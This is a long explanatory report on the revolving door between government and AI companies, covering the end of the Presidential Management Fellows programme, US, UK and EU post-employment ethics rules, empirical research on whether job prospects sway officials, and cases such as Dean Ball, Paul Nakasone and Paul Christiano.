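The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which older career guides often recommend, ended in 2025. President Carter created it in 1977 for people with advanced degrees, and for decades it was the best-known way to enter the civil service with a good chance of becoming a manager. Fellows spent two years in an agency and could then move into a permanent post.

President Trump ordered the closure of the Presidential Management Fellows programme on 19 February 2025. OPM cancelled the announcement of that year's finalists and removed the programme from the regulations in August, when fewer than 650 fellows remained, according to its *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025). Agencies had already dismissed hundreds or put them on leave, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025).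 For the remaining fellows, OPM cut the programme from two years to one and told agencies how to move them into ordinary jobs.

OPM argued that agencies could recruit the same people through other programmes and that closing the Presidential Management Fellows Program would save at least $3.7 million a year. That is roughly $11,000 for each of the 330 or so fellows who would have finished each year. Whether closing it was worthwhile depends on how many of these people will now join government another way, which OPM didn't estimate. Agencies can still hire through the Internship Program and the Recent Graduates Program, but neither has an equally prestigious central competition.

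The administration also closed 18F, a team of technologists inside the General Services Administration, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, FedScoop reported. Some Presidential Innovation Fellows lost their jobs in the mass firings of February 2025, although the programme has since recruited a new class. Fixed-term staff have little protection when an administration wants to cut jobs. Fellows paid by a nonprofit are safer, but only while their host office survives.

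### Where alumni go

Several programmes publish figures on what their alumni do next. Almost all of these come from the programmes themselves, and they count different things.

| Programme | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 90% | Alumni who moved into full-time policy or government roles |
| US Digital Corps, 2026 graduates | 87% | Graduates continuing in full-time government roles |
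| US Digital Corps, 2022 group | 95% | Graduates planning to stay in the career civil service |
| TechCongress | 24% | Fellows who became full-time congressional staff |

The Digital Corps, a two-year programme for early-career technologists, had 71 graduates in 2026, its largest graduating cohort so far (Kuang, 2026). The programme's 2022 figure comes from GSA (2024) and records what graduates planned to do. TechCongress counted 30 conversions among its first 123 fellows. The rest went on to other public and private jobs, so the low figure doesn't mean that three-quarters left policy. Horizon's share would probably be lower if it counted only people who stayed in government, because some of its fellows serve in think tanks.

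The only outside assessment among these sources is favourable to Horizon but cautious. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to advise donors, reported that everyone who had finished the programme so far had stayed in policy or public service. The fellows interviewed felt Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but the report concluded that it was too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence. People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and the fellows had reason to speak well of a programme that had paid them.

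Selective admission makes all these figures weak evidence of what a programme achieves. Fellowships look for able people who want a career in policy, and many of them would have found a policy job anyway. If 90% of a programme's alumni worked in policy five years later, along with 70% of the finalists it narrowly rejected, the fellowship would have changed the careers of about 20 in every hundred alumni. If only 30% of those finalists worked in policy, the figure would be about 60.

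Programmes could make this comparison themselves, since they know whom they interviewed and turned down, but none seems to have published one. Until they do, the most convincing cases are people who would have been unlikely to get in on their own, such as a software engineer with no political contacts who becomes a committee aide. TechCongress's 30 staffers may include a fair number of these, because the programme deliberately recruits people without policy experience.

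The figures also describe people soon after they finish, so an alumnus who took a permanent federal job in 2024 and lost it in the 2025 firings could still count as a success.

### Dean Ball's months in the White House

Dean Ball was well known in AI policy before entering government. He had worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and wrote a widely read newsletter on AI law. In spring 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser and was a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July. He left in August, after about four months, for another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation.

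In June 2026 OpenAI announced that Ball would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, from 6 July and report to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. According to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026), the team will work on the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society. Ball told Axios that he would also work on OpenAI's internal governance. He is keeping a role at the foundation.

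Ball's writing earned him the reputation that got him the White House job, and it probably also accounts for much of OpenAI's interest in him. In his statement, Kwon praised the time Ball had spent thinking about risk, governance and policy, and said he expected Ball to "pressure-test" the company's ideas. He didn't mention Ball's contacts or time in office, but a company has good reason to play those down when it hires someone who recently wrote government policy.

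His time in office gave him some things that writing couldn't. He had helped write a national plan, which showed that he could turn opinions into text that several departments would accept. He also saw how this administration makes decisions, at a time when its written procedures were a poor guide. That knowledge was valuable to OpenAI in June 2026, just after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Some of his contacts had already lost value by then, because the president's leading AI advisers were moving on.

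News reports emphasized the White House role much more than Kwon did. The Next Web called Ball the architect of the government's AI plan and noted that his move blurred the line between writing rules and benefiting from them. The role therefore made him more prominent but also exposed him to a suspicion that an independent writer would not have faced.

He gave up little by spending four months in office. Under the assumptions used for the one-year fellow, a stint that short needs to raise a person's later effectiveness by only 3–4% to be worthwhile. If helping to write the plan was worth more than another four months of commentary, his stint was worthwhile even if it didn't make him more effective later.

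Few people can follow this path from the start, because the White House rarely gives senior advisory posts to people whose work it doesn't know. A newcomer can instead start with a fellowship as a first credential, then publish on the subject it covered. Ball's career suggests that writing deserves at least as much effort as seeking a government title, and a newcomer can start writing without anyone's permission.

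## Legal limits on former officials

American rules mostly let former officials take any job, but limit whom they may contact once they have it. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described the system this way, with a narrow exception for people who award government contracts, and the basic design has changed little since. Under these rules, Dean Ball could legally join OpenAI within a year of leaving the White House.

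### The main federal rules

Most of the limits come from section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, and breaking them is a crime. They apply when a former official contacts the government on someone else's behalf to influence a decision.

| Who | What they may not do | How long |
|---|---|---|
| All executive branch staff | Contact federal officials about a specific matter they worked on | As long as the matter lasts |
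| Supervisors | Contact federal officials about a specific matter that was under their authority in their last year | 2 years |
| Senior staff, generals and admirals | Contact their old agency about any matter | 1 year |
| Cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff | Contact their old department, or top appointees anywhere in the executive branch, about any matter | 2 years |
| Better-paid House staff | Contact their old member's office or committee | 1 year |
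| Better-paid Senate staff | Contact anyone in the Senate | 1 year |

Whether a former official counts as "senior" depends mostly on pay. In the executive branch, the threshold is 86.5% of a deputy cabinet secretary's salary, or about $197,000 in 2026. Regional pay supplements don't count, so even a GS-15 falls below it. For congressional staff, the threshold is 75% of a member's salary, or $130,500, and most junior aides earn less.

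A specific matter is one in which the government deals with an identified person or company, such as a contract, licence application, investigation or lawsuit. The official's part in it must have been significant, but it can have been brief. *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the example of a tax lawyer who advises a colleague on one stage of a lawsuit and has no further involvement. The lifetime ban still applies to that lawyer, even if the case runs for another ten years. Scheduling the meetings or checking the budget wouldn't trigger the ban.

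Former officials can usually help an employer behind the scenes, but there are exceptions. For a year after leaving government, people who took part in a trade or treaty negotiation may not use restricted information from it to advise anyone about those talks, and former senior officials may not advise a foreign government on how to influence American decisions. Someone who helped negotiate an international AI treaty could be subject to both rules.

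### Looking for a job while still in office

Section 208 of the same U.S. Code chapter, *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), applies before an official leaves, making it a crime to work on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* extend the duty to step back from a company's matters to the period before any negotiation. The duty applies once an official sends the company a résumé or answers a recruiter with anything other than a refusal. Offering to talk after the current project ends doesn't count as a refusal. An official who sends an unsolicited résumé and gets no response for two months can return to the company's matters. Senior officials must also tell their ethics office within three business days of starting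 to negotiate.

Section 208 covers contracts and investigations, but it can also apply to a draft rule aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, such as the few that train frontier models. Much of the work in an office like CAISI concerns those companies, so an evaluator who applies for a job at one of them may have to hand over a large part of their work. Asking the ethics office before applying is sensible, because the evaluator's boss will probably have to reassign the work and will want to know why.

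### Contracting, the military and intelligence

Under the Procurement Integrity Act, an official who chose the winner of a contract worth more than $10 million, led the technical evaluation or managed the programme may not accept pay from that contractor for a year. They can still join a division that makes different products, but this exception is of little use if the company mainly sells one kind of AI model. CAISI's testing agreements aren't purchases, so the rule doesn't normally cover its evaluators.

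Section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018 also restricts lobbying by senior military officers. Three- and four-star officers may not lobby the executive branch on Defense Department matters for two years after they leave, and one- and two-star officers may not for one year. The rule also covers civilians of equivalent rank. It is stricter than section 207 because it extends to research and planning for other people's lobbying. General Nakasone joined OpenAI's board a few months after retiring in 2024, but the rule barred him from helping the company lobby the Pentagon until 2026.

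Congress tightened the rules for intelligence staff in 2022, after three former US intelligence and military personnel admitted to hacking for a company in the United Arab Emirates. People who held certain sensitive posts may not do national security, intelligence or military work for any foreign government for 30 months after leaving. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. The law also covers companies that a foreign government controls or finances, so a former NSA analyst should get legal advice before working for a Gulf state's AI company.

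### An evaluator joins the company whose model she tested

Suppose a mid-level evaluator at CAISI, who supervises nobody, spends three months testing a company's new model before its release. She writes part of the report, and a year later she joins the company's policy team. She has to stop working on the company's models at CAISI as soon as she applies for the job.

After she leaves, the lifetime ban covers the test, because the test almost certainly counts as a specific matter. The regulations treat a company's discussions with an agency about a particular product and its safety data as a specific matter, even before the company files an application. She can't phone CAISI to argue that it judged the model too harshly, or make that argument to the NSA, the White House or a federal court. Sending new test results to get a better verdict would also break the rule, even if her letter were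 purely factual. She should stay away from meetings about the test, because her presence could count as an attempt to influence officials even if she didn't speak.

The ban lasts only as long as that matter does, so it matters whether the company's next model counts as a new matter. The regulations describe a Navy engineer who worked on an oil spill cleanup, one job under a large contract, and then joined the contractor. The Navy could treat a later job under the same contract, removing lead paint in another state, as a separate matter because the engineer hadn't worked on the contract as a whole. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who tested one model might be able to discuss the next one, especially if the tests were quite different. Someone who negotiated the agreement covering all the company's models probably couldn't. CAISI's ethics office would have to decide, and she should ask it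 in writing.

The two-year ban doesn't apply to her because, under the regulations, staff who supervise nobody aren't officially responsible for their own assignments. Her salary is too low for the one-year ban to apply.

She can still do a great deal for the company:

- She can tell her new colleagues whom to approach at CAISI and what to say. The regulations allow a former official to write a paper of exactly this kind for a contractor, so long as someone else makes the contact.
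- She can lobby CAISI and the rest of the Commerce Department on general rules from her first day. A rule that requires testing of all frontier models would be general even if only three or four companies now make them.
- She can discuss the test itself with members of Congress and their staff, unless someone from an agency is there to represent it.
- She can write a newspaper article about the test, or speak about it at a large conference that the government isn't sponsoring.

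The company should leave her name off any paper it sends to CAISI about the test. Even an unsigned paper counts as a contact if she expects officials to recognise it as hers. She also must not disclose classified information or other companies' secrets.

These rules restrict her use of contacts much more than her use of knowledge. She may not try to persuade a former colleague to reconsider the result, but she can explain to the company how that colleague weighs evidence, and someone on the policy team can call the colleague the same afternoon.

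### A senior official, or a move to a think tank

Higher-ranking officials face broader limits. If CAISI's director earned enough to count as senior, the one-year ban would cover every subject, including general rules, but it might apply to only part of the Commerce Department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Agency Components for Purposes of 18 U.S.C. 207(c)* lists the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, separately from the Bureau of Industry and Security. A former director could therefore lobby the bureau about export controls on AI models while still barred from lobbying CAISI.

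That division doesn't help people on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees. The head of the institute would have to avoid the whole Commerce Department for a year. Dan Driscoll, who left as Secretary of the Army in September 2026, was also on that scale, so he probably can't contact anyone in the Defense Department on OpenAI's behalf until September 2027. The Pentagon lobbying rule may restrict him for longer. His advisory job, as OpenAI describes it, fits within these limits.

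The same law applies at a think tank, but it usually matters less there because think tanks mostly publish research and comment on general policy. An evaluator who moved to one could do that work at once, but she still couldn't ask CAISI on the think tank's behalf to change its finding on the model she had tested, even as an unpaid volunteer. The law would restrict a senior official more, because briefing former colleagues is a large part of think tank work and the one-year ban forbids it.

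Senior officials face fewer limits after leaving government if they join a university rather than a think tank. The one-year and two-year cooling-off periods don't apply to someone acting for an accredited university as its employee, but think tanks have no such exemption. A former CAISI director at a university's AI policy centre could brief CAISI in the first month, while one at an independent think tank would have to wait a year. Either could give a talk or testify under oath before Congress during that year.

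### Presidential ethics pledges

Presidents can add to these rules by making appointees sign a pledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Employee Restrictions* traces the practice to Bill Clinton. Obama, Trump and Biden also required pledges, but George W. Bush did not. Trump's first pledge banned appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years, but he cancelled it on the last day of his first term. Biden's pledge set the ban at two years. For one year, it also barred former senior appointees from helping others lobby, which section 207 generally allows.

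Trump revoked Biden's ethics order for appointees on 20 January 2025 (State and Federal Communications, *Biden's Ethics Executive Order for Appointees Revoked*, 2025), and by late July 2026 he had not replaced it. In 2023, he promised to ban former officials from working for companies they had regulated. In early 2026, PolitiFact rated the promise "Stalled".

Shaw (2026), in *Former Trump Officials Are Lobbying the Agencies They Just Left*, reviewed lobbying disclosures for April to June 2026. Adam Suess, who was acting assistant secretary for land and minerals at the Interior Department until late February, was already lobbying that department for an agricultural company. Harrison Fields, a White House press official until August 2025, was lobbying the White House and the Commerce Department. His clients included a chipmaker and a quantum computing firm that Commerce had picked for $100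 million in proposed funding.

Shaw writes that none of this is illegal and attributes that to the missing pledge. That explanation is incomplete, because the one-year ban on senior officials is still in force. Whether the ban applies depends on a person's salary and which office they contact.

The repeal also seems to have freed Biden's appointees from promises they had already signed. Most of them left in January 2025, so a two-year ban would have lasted until January 2027. Former Biden officials at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore begin lobbying their old agencies sooner than they had expected, although the Trump administration may not have been receptive. Career staff such as the CAISI evaluator never had to sign these promises.

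### Enforcement

Ethics officers in each agency advise people before and after they leave. When an agency suspects a crime, it has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person broke the law wilfully. The government can also sue for $50,000 per violation or the amount the person earned from it, whichever is more.

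Prosecutions are rare. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflict of Interest Prosecution Surveys Index (by Statute)* lists 42 cases under section 207 from 1990 to 2024, slightly more than one a year, with eleven in the last ten years of that period. Section 208 produced 48 cases in the same ten years, but it also covers officials who own shares in a company affected by their work, so fewer than 48 involved a job offer. One tally of referrals by the Office of Government Ethics shows a similar pattern, with four under section 207 and seven under section 208.

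Low numbers could mean that former officials obey the law, that the law forbids very little, or that nobody catches the offenders. All three are probably true to some extent. Many former officials work for companies whose lawyers check these rules carefully, and they can often legally get the same result by asking a colleague to call. But a private phone call to an old friend leaves little trace, and lobbying disclosures name the agencies a lobbyist contacted rather than the people.

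Enforcement may also have weakened recently. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), which advocates stricter ethics rules, examined the reports that more than 140 federal offices filed for 2025. It found lower compliance with ethics rules and a persistent failure to report and prosecute violations. Its conclusion about prosecution is hard to test because unreported offences can't be counted.

Pledges have been even harder to enforce. Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Hill that nobody enforced Trump's first-term pledge (*Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions*). If he is right, its five-year ban looked much stricter than section 207 but may have had less effect on anyone willing to ignore it.

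### Britain and the European Union

British and EU rules can delay or block a former official's new job, which American law seldom does. Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, ministers and senior officials must seek advice on any new job for two years after leaving. Junior civil servants usually have to apply only if the job is connected to their official work. Their own department can then approve the move, impose a waiting period or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying. An evaluator who left the UK's AI Security Institute for a company whose model she had tested would probably have to apply.

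The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments handled the most senior cases until the government abolished it in October 2025. In one of its last cases, it cleared the former prime minister Rishi Sunak to advise Anthropic and Microsoft, on condition that he didn't lobby the government for them until July 2026, two years after he left office. The committee had no power to punish people who ignored it, and critics had called it toothless for years. The Civil Service Commission now deals with senior officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards deals with former ministers. Breaking the rules still isn't a crime, but former ministers may have to give up their severance pay after a serious breach.

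EU officials must tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their work in the previous three years and could harm the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If the institution does not reply within 30 working days, the job is considered approved. Former senior officials also may not lobby their old colleagues on matters they were responsible for during the first year after leaving.

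An evaluator at the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, could therefore have to turn down a job that her American counterpart could start immediately. The Commission has seldom forbidden staff to take a job, however. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, examined 100 of the Commission's decisions on staff moves and in 2022 urged it to forbid moves temporarily when conditions on the new job would be too hard to monitor.

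## Whether the revolving door changes official decisions

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the organisations it regulates, buys from or funds. Legal limits on former officials mostly apply after they leave, but critics also worry about their conduct in office. An official who hopes to join a company may treat it leniently. If enough officials do this, the result is regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the interests of those it oversees.

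The hope of a job in industry does sometimes change official decisions. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, give the example of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official who pleaded guilty to corruption charges over a plan to lease refuelling aircraft from Boeing. Such cases don't show how often this happens in ordinary decisions, though, and some economists think the hope of a job makes many officials stricter.

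### Two ways ambition could work

If companies hire former officials mainly for their influence with old colleagues, an ambitious official has a reason to be lenient. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that officials and firms can learn what to expect from past behaviour and industry norms, so they don't need to make a deal that an investigator could find.

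Officials who hope to work for the companies they regulate might go easy on them to win a job, or might enforce the rules hard to show their skill. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call these the rent-seeking and human capital hypotheses. If companies mainly want people who understand complicated rules, officials have reason to master the rules and enforce them hard, because a company that has lost to a well-prepared government lawyer may want to hire that lawyer.

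| What researchers compare | If officials court employers | If officials show their skill |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who later leave for industry, and staff who stay | Leavers are softer | Leavers are tougher |
| One official's treatment of a future employer, and of other firms | Softer on the future employer | No softer on the future employer |
| Years when firms hire heavily, and lean years | Softer when firms are hiring | Tougher when firms are hiring |
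| Behaviour before and after a rule makes leaving less attractive | Tougher afterwards | Less tough afterwards |

Comparing leavers with stayers is the easiest test and the least reliable, because the two groups may differ in talent or outlook.

Some often-cited evidence fits both hypotheses. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced hiring a former regulator, but investors could have valued either the regulator's influence or their expertise.

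Counts of job moves have the same limitation. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) identified 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials of the Defense Department who worked for 14 large contractors in 2019. The contractors employed about 1.7% of such officials who had left since 2014 and about 2.5% of everyone else who left, so they weren't attracting an unusually large share of the people with power over contracts. GAO warned that the public might suspect favouritism, but it didn't examine whether any official had decided a contract differently.

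### Patent examiners

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and traces which examiners later joined the law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners are junior, typically at GS-9 to GS-11 after two years, but they have a lot of discretion because busy supervisors tend to approve their decisions without much checking. A patent attorney in private practice can start on as much as $160,000.

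Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a short equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how much patent protection the examiner gives a firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms add up to the protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves, with η as the part that may be linked to x. Capture means that θ is above zero. But an examiner might approve a firm's applications because they admire its work, and later join the firm for the same reason. The firm would then get more patents even if θ were zero.

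This problem is easier to address at the patent office, which assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't pick out easy ones from a favourite firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how an examiner treated the eventual employer with how the same examiner treated other firms. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5–11.9 percentage points. The low end comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for how readily each examiner grants patents and how often each firm gets them.

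Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them. When Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded the firm that did hire an examiner, they still found that grant rates were 6.2–11% higher for other firms in the same postal district. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near the university where they had studied, and the university's location helped predict where they would find work. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern.

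The extra patents seem to have been worse, since patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents.

This is strong evidence that hopes of a job can distort decisions, though Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same data as an explicit bargain. They also warn against concluding that the government should restrict where examiners work next. Such a rule might deter able people from joining, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

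### Lawyers, prosecutors and bank regulators

deHaan and colleagues studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, and found almost the opposite. They collected the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The measures of toughness were the damages the SEC won, whether its lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

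In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger sums than their colleagues. The two groups were about equally likely to secure criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who went to firms specialising in SEC defence were tougher on all three measures, so these firms apparently hired the people who had been toughest on their clients. When the future employer ranked at the 75th percentile for SEC defence work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

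However, lawyers bound for the specialist firms were softer on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many SEC alumni. Talent could explain part of the main result, since good lawyers win bigger penalties and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that good lawyers who left for other firms should then have been tougher too, but they weren't.

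A bigger gap is that the data begin only after the SEC has filed a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. If an official dropped an investigation as a favour to a firm, the data would not include it.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that departures from American banking agencies rose when enforcement was intense, although recruitment rose by more. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, regulators should have left more often when enforcement was slack. In a 2015 post on Liberty Street Economics, a New York Federal Reserve blog, they explained the pattern by "regulatory schooling", the idea that regulators gain knowledge that banks will pay for. That explanation is reasonable, but the figures describe flows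 of staff, not individual decisions, so they would not reveal a minority of regulators who did favours for banks.

Newer studies have found more leniency. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, followed 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled 1,588 corporate cases in 16 districts from 2001 to mid-2025. Of the prosecutors, 460 moved to private practice. With other factors held constant, a company had a 37% chance of a lenient outcome, such as a dismissal or an agreement not to prosecute, if its prosecutor later moved to private practice, compared with 30% otherwise. Fines were also about $28,500 smaller. The leniency was clearest when the company was defended by a big law firm, the most likely future employer.

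Miller and Curry don't claim to have proved causation, because offices don't assign cases to prosecutors at random. An agreement not to prosecute can also reflect a prosecutor's skill if the company gives something valuable in return. Still, their finding makes it harder to treat the SEC lawyers as typical of government lawyers.

These studies identify ambitious officials only by their later departure. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, observed ambition in people still in office. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies only at or above a certain salary, so officials who want to keep a lobbying career open have a reason to stay just below it. Using payroll records of 22 million federal employees, they found suspicious clusters of salaries just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including several financial regulators. They estimate that 49% of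 the regulators in such agencies responded to the incentive, accepting a pay cut of about $6,400.

The effect on decisions could be tested at the SEC, whose staff were exempt from the ban until 2013. The clusters appeared there only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers paid above the threshold then increased their enforcement activity. They became tougher when their outside prospects worsened, which fits the leniency hypothesis.

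This doesn't necessarily contradict deHaan and colleagues, who measured how hard lawyers fought in cases the SEC had already brought. An ambitious lawyer could start fewer cases and still fight hard in each. The salary finding has little relevance to most civil servants, because General Schedule pay never reaches the threshold.

I expect the revolving door's effect on official decisions to vary with the job, and the evidence supports that. Leniency is easiest where an official makes many small decisions that few people review. Open litigation lets an official show skill publicly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) makes the same general point about differences between agencies.

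### Effects after the move, and in the opposite direction

A former official can also affect public decisions from outside government. Emery and Faccio traced more than 420,000 top executives and board members at nearly 13,000 firms and identified those who had worked in any of 187 federal agencies. Firms became almost twice as likely to win contracts only after they hired a former official. If officials had traded favours for jobs, contracts should have increased before the hire. Emery and Faccio found no systematic sign of such trades, even among presidential appointees.

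Taxpayers may still have lost money. Contracts that firms won after hiring a former official were more than twice as likely to be renegotiated at a higher price. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, so complexity doesn't explain it. A firm can bid low to win and ask for more later, and someone who knows the agency's procedures can help with both steps. Emery and Faccio estimate the cost at nearly $30 billion from 2000 to 2018. Some of that may reflect firms that hired former officials because they already planned to seek more government work, an objection Kalmenovitz and colleagues raise to studies of this type. The finding is relevant to frontier AI companies, which hire former officials partly to manage sales to government.

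People who move from industry into government may bring loyalties with them. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, studied SEC staff who used to work for audit firms. According to Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, those staff were less likely to catch an error in a company's accounts if their old firm had audited the company, even though they had no financial stake in the result. The bias faded as they spent more years in government. But deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who hadn't, though their sample was smaller.

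### What this suggests about AI officials

None of these studies covers people who work on AI. Of the officials studied, patent examiners are probably the most similar to export licensing officers, since both handle individual applications from firms that might hire them. But the State, Defense and Energy departments also review chip export licences, which makes it harder for a licensing officer to quietly favour a firm.

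A CAISI evaluator has better reasons to be tough. Frontier companies pay people to find dangerous flaws in models, and an evaluator who finds one that a company missed has shown that skill to a likely employer. The company sees the results even if the public doesn't.

The temptation to favour a company would come when the evaluator decides how serious a flaw is. A finding that delays a release costs the company far more than one that leads to a small repair. Experts can honestly disagree about severity, as they did over Fable 5, so a biased judgement would be hard to recognise. Researchers also could not repeat the patent study at CAISI, because CAISI tests few models, from a handful of companies, and publishes very little about them.

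### Matheny, Buchanan and Open Philanthropy

The best-documented AI dispute concerns officials' past funders. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported, from records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan, then a senior figure at CSET, on temporary assignment from the university. Buchanan helped write the administration's AI policies.

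Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money, giving it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep Biden's export controls.

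Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained about such arrangements in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He named Moskovitz and wrote of "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside to advance an anti-competitive agenda.

Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from President Biden and his senior aides. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He also pointed out that Congress created these details to bring academics into government, and that Trump has used them to hire AI experts too.

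The records establish the connections but not that they changed any official decision. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan during the detail, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the foundation wasn't funding his White House work. Chip controls served an aim he says he had long held, and Anthropic's letter came years after he took the post. Better evidence of influence would be a position he took that helped Anthropic and contradicted his earlier views, but the Examiner gives no example of one.

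Cruz's complaint does point to a subtler kind of influence. A foundation that pays for most of a research centre affects which specialists can build a career in its subject, and therefore whom an official like Matheny knows when a post opens. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such funding can give one school of thought a larger share of government jobs even if everyone in it acts honestly. Moskovitz seems to have recognised that the overlap looked bad, since in 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

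### The objection to Horizon's funding

Critics make a similar complaint about Horizon, whose fellowship Open Philanthropy helped create and initially funded. The complaint is stronger here in one respect, because Horizon uses donors' money to pay its fellows while they work in congressional or agency offices, whereas the government paid Buchanan.

Horizon's strongest defence is that the host office chooses the fellow and directs the work. A staffer who kept pushing a funder's agenda against the member's wishes would soon be given little work. Fellows also have no obvious financial interest in Anthropic's success.

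That defence doesn't cover the earlier stages. Horizon decides whom to accept and what to teach them before any office meets them. An office with no other AI specialist may also find it hard to notice that its fellow worries about some risks much more than others. A wider range of donors, like the one TechCongress has, would help. Offices could also ask a fellow's critics for a second opinion, which requires only time.

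### Paul Nakasone and Paul Christiano

General Paul Nakasone's move from the NSA to OpenAI's board in 2024 drew criticism. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military policy, called the appointment another example of the revolving door and noted that OpenAI had recently dropped its ban on military uses. Edward Snowden called it a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth".

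Neither critic identified a decision that Nakasone had made in OpenAI's favour. The NSA didn't regulate AI developers at the time, so there were few such decisions to make. The critics mostly worried that OpenAI might later help with surveillance or win military contracts. OpenAI put him on its safety and security committee, where his experience of defending networks is relevant. The law barred him from lobbying the Pentagon for two years. A director who made the same move today would raise a more serious question, because the NSA director now decides which models count as covered frontier models.

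Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later joined the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, where he worked on testing frontier models. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that he was joining its board and its safety and security committee.

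News reports were unclear about whether Christiano was still an official when he joined OpenAI's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his CAISI post in the past tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI and said that in that role he would take no part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations. The foundation's account is the most direct, and it means that he was still in government when he joined.

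He has withdrawn from all evaluations, not only those of OpenAI's models, which makes sense because a bad result for a competitor could also benefit OpenAI. But CAISI loses the help of one of its most experienced people on its central task. He also has less formal power at the company than some reports implied. Axios reported that he was on the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

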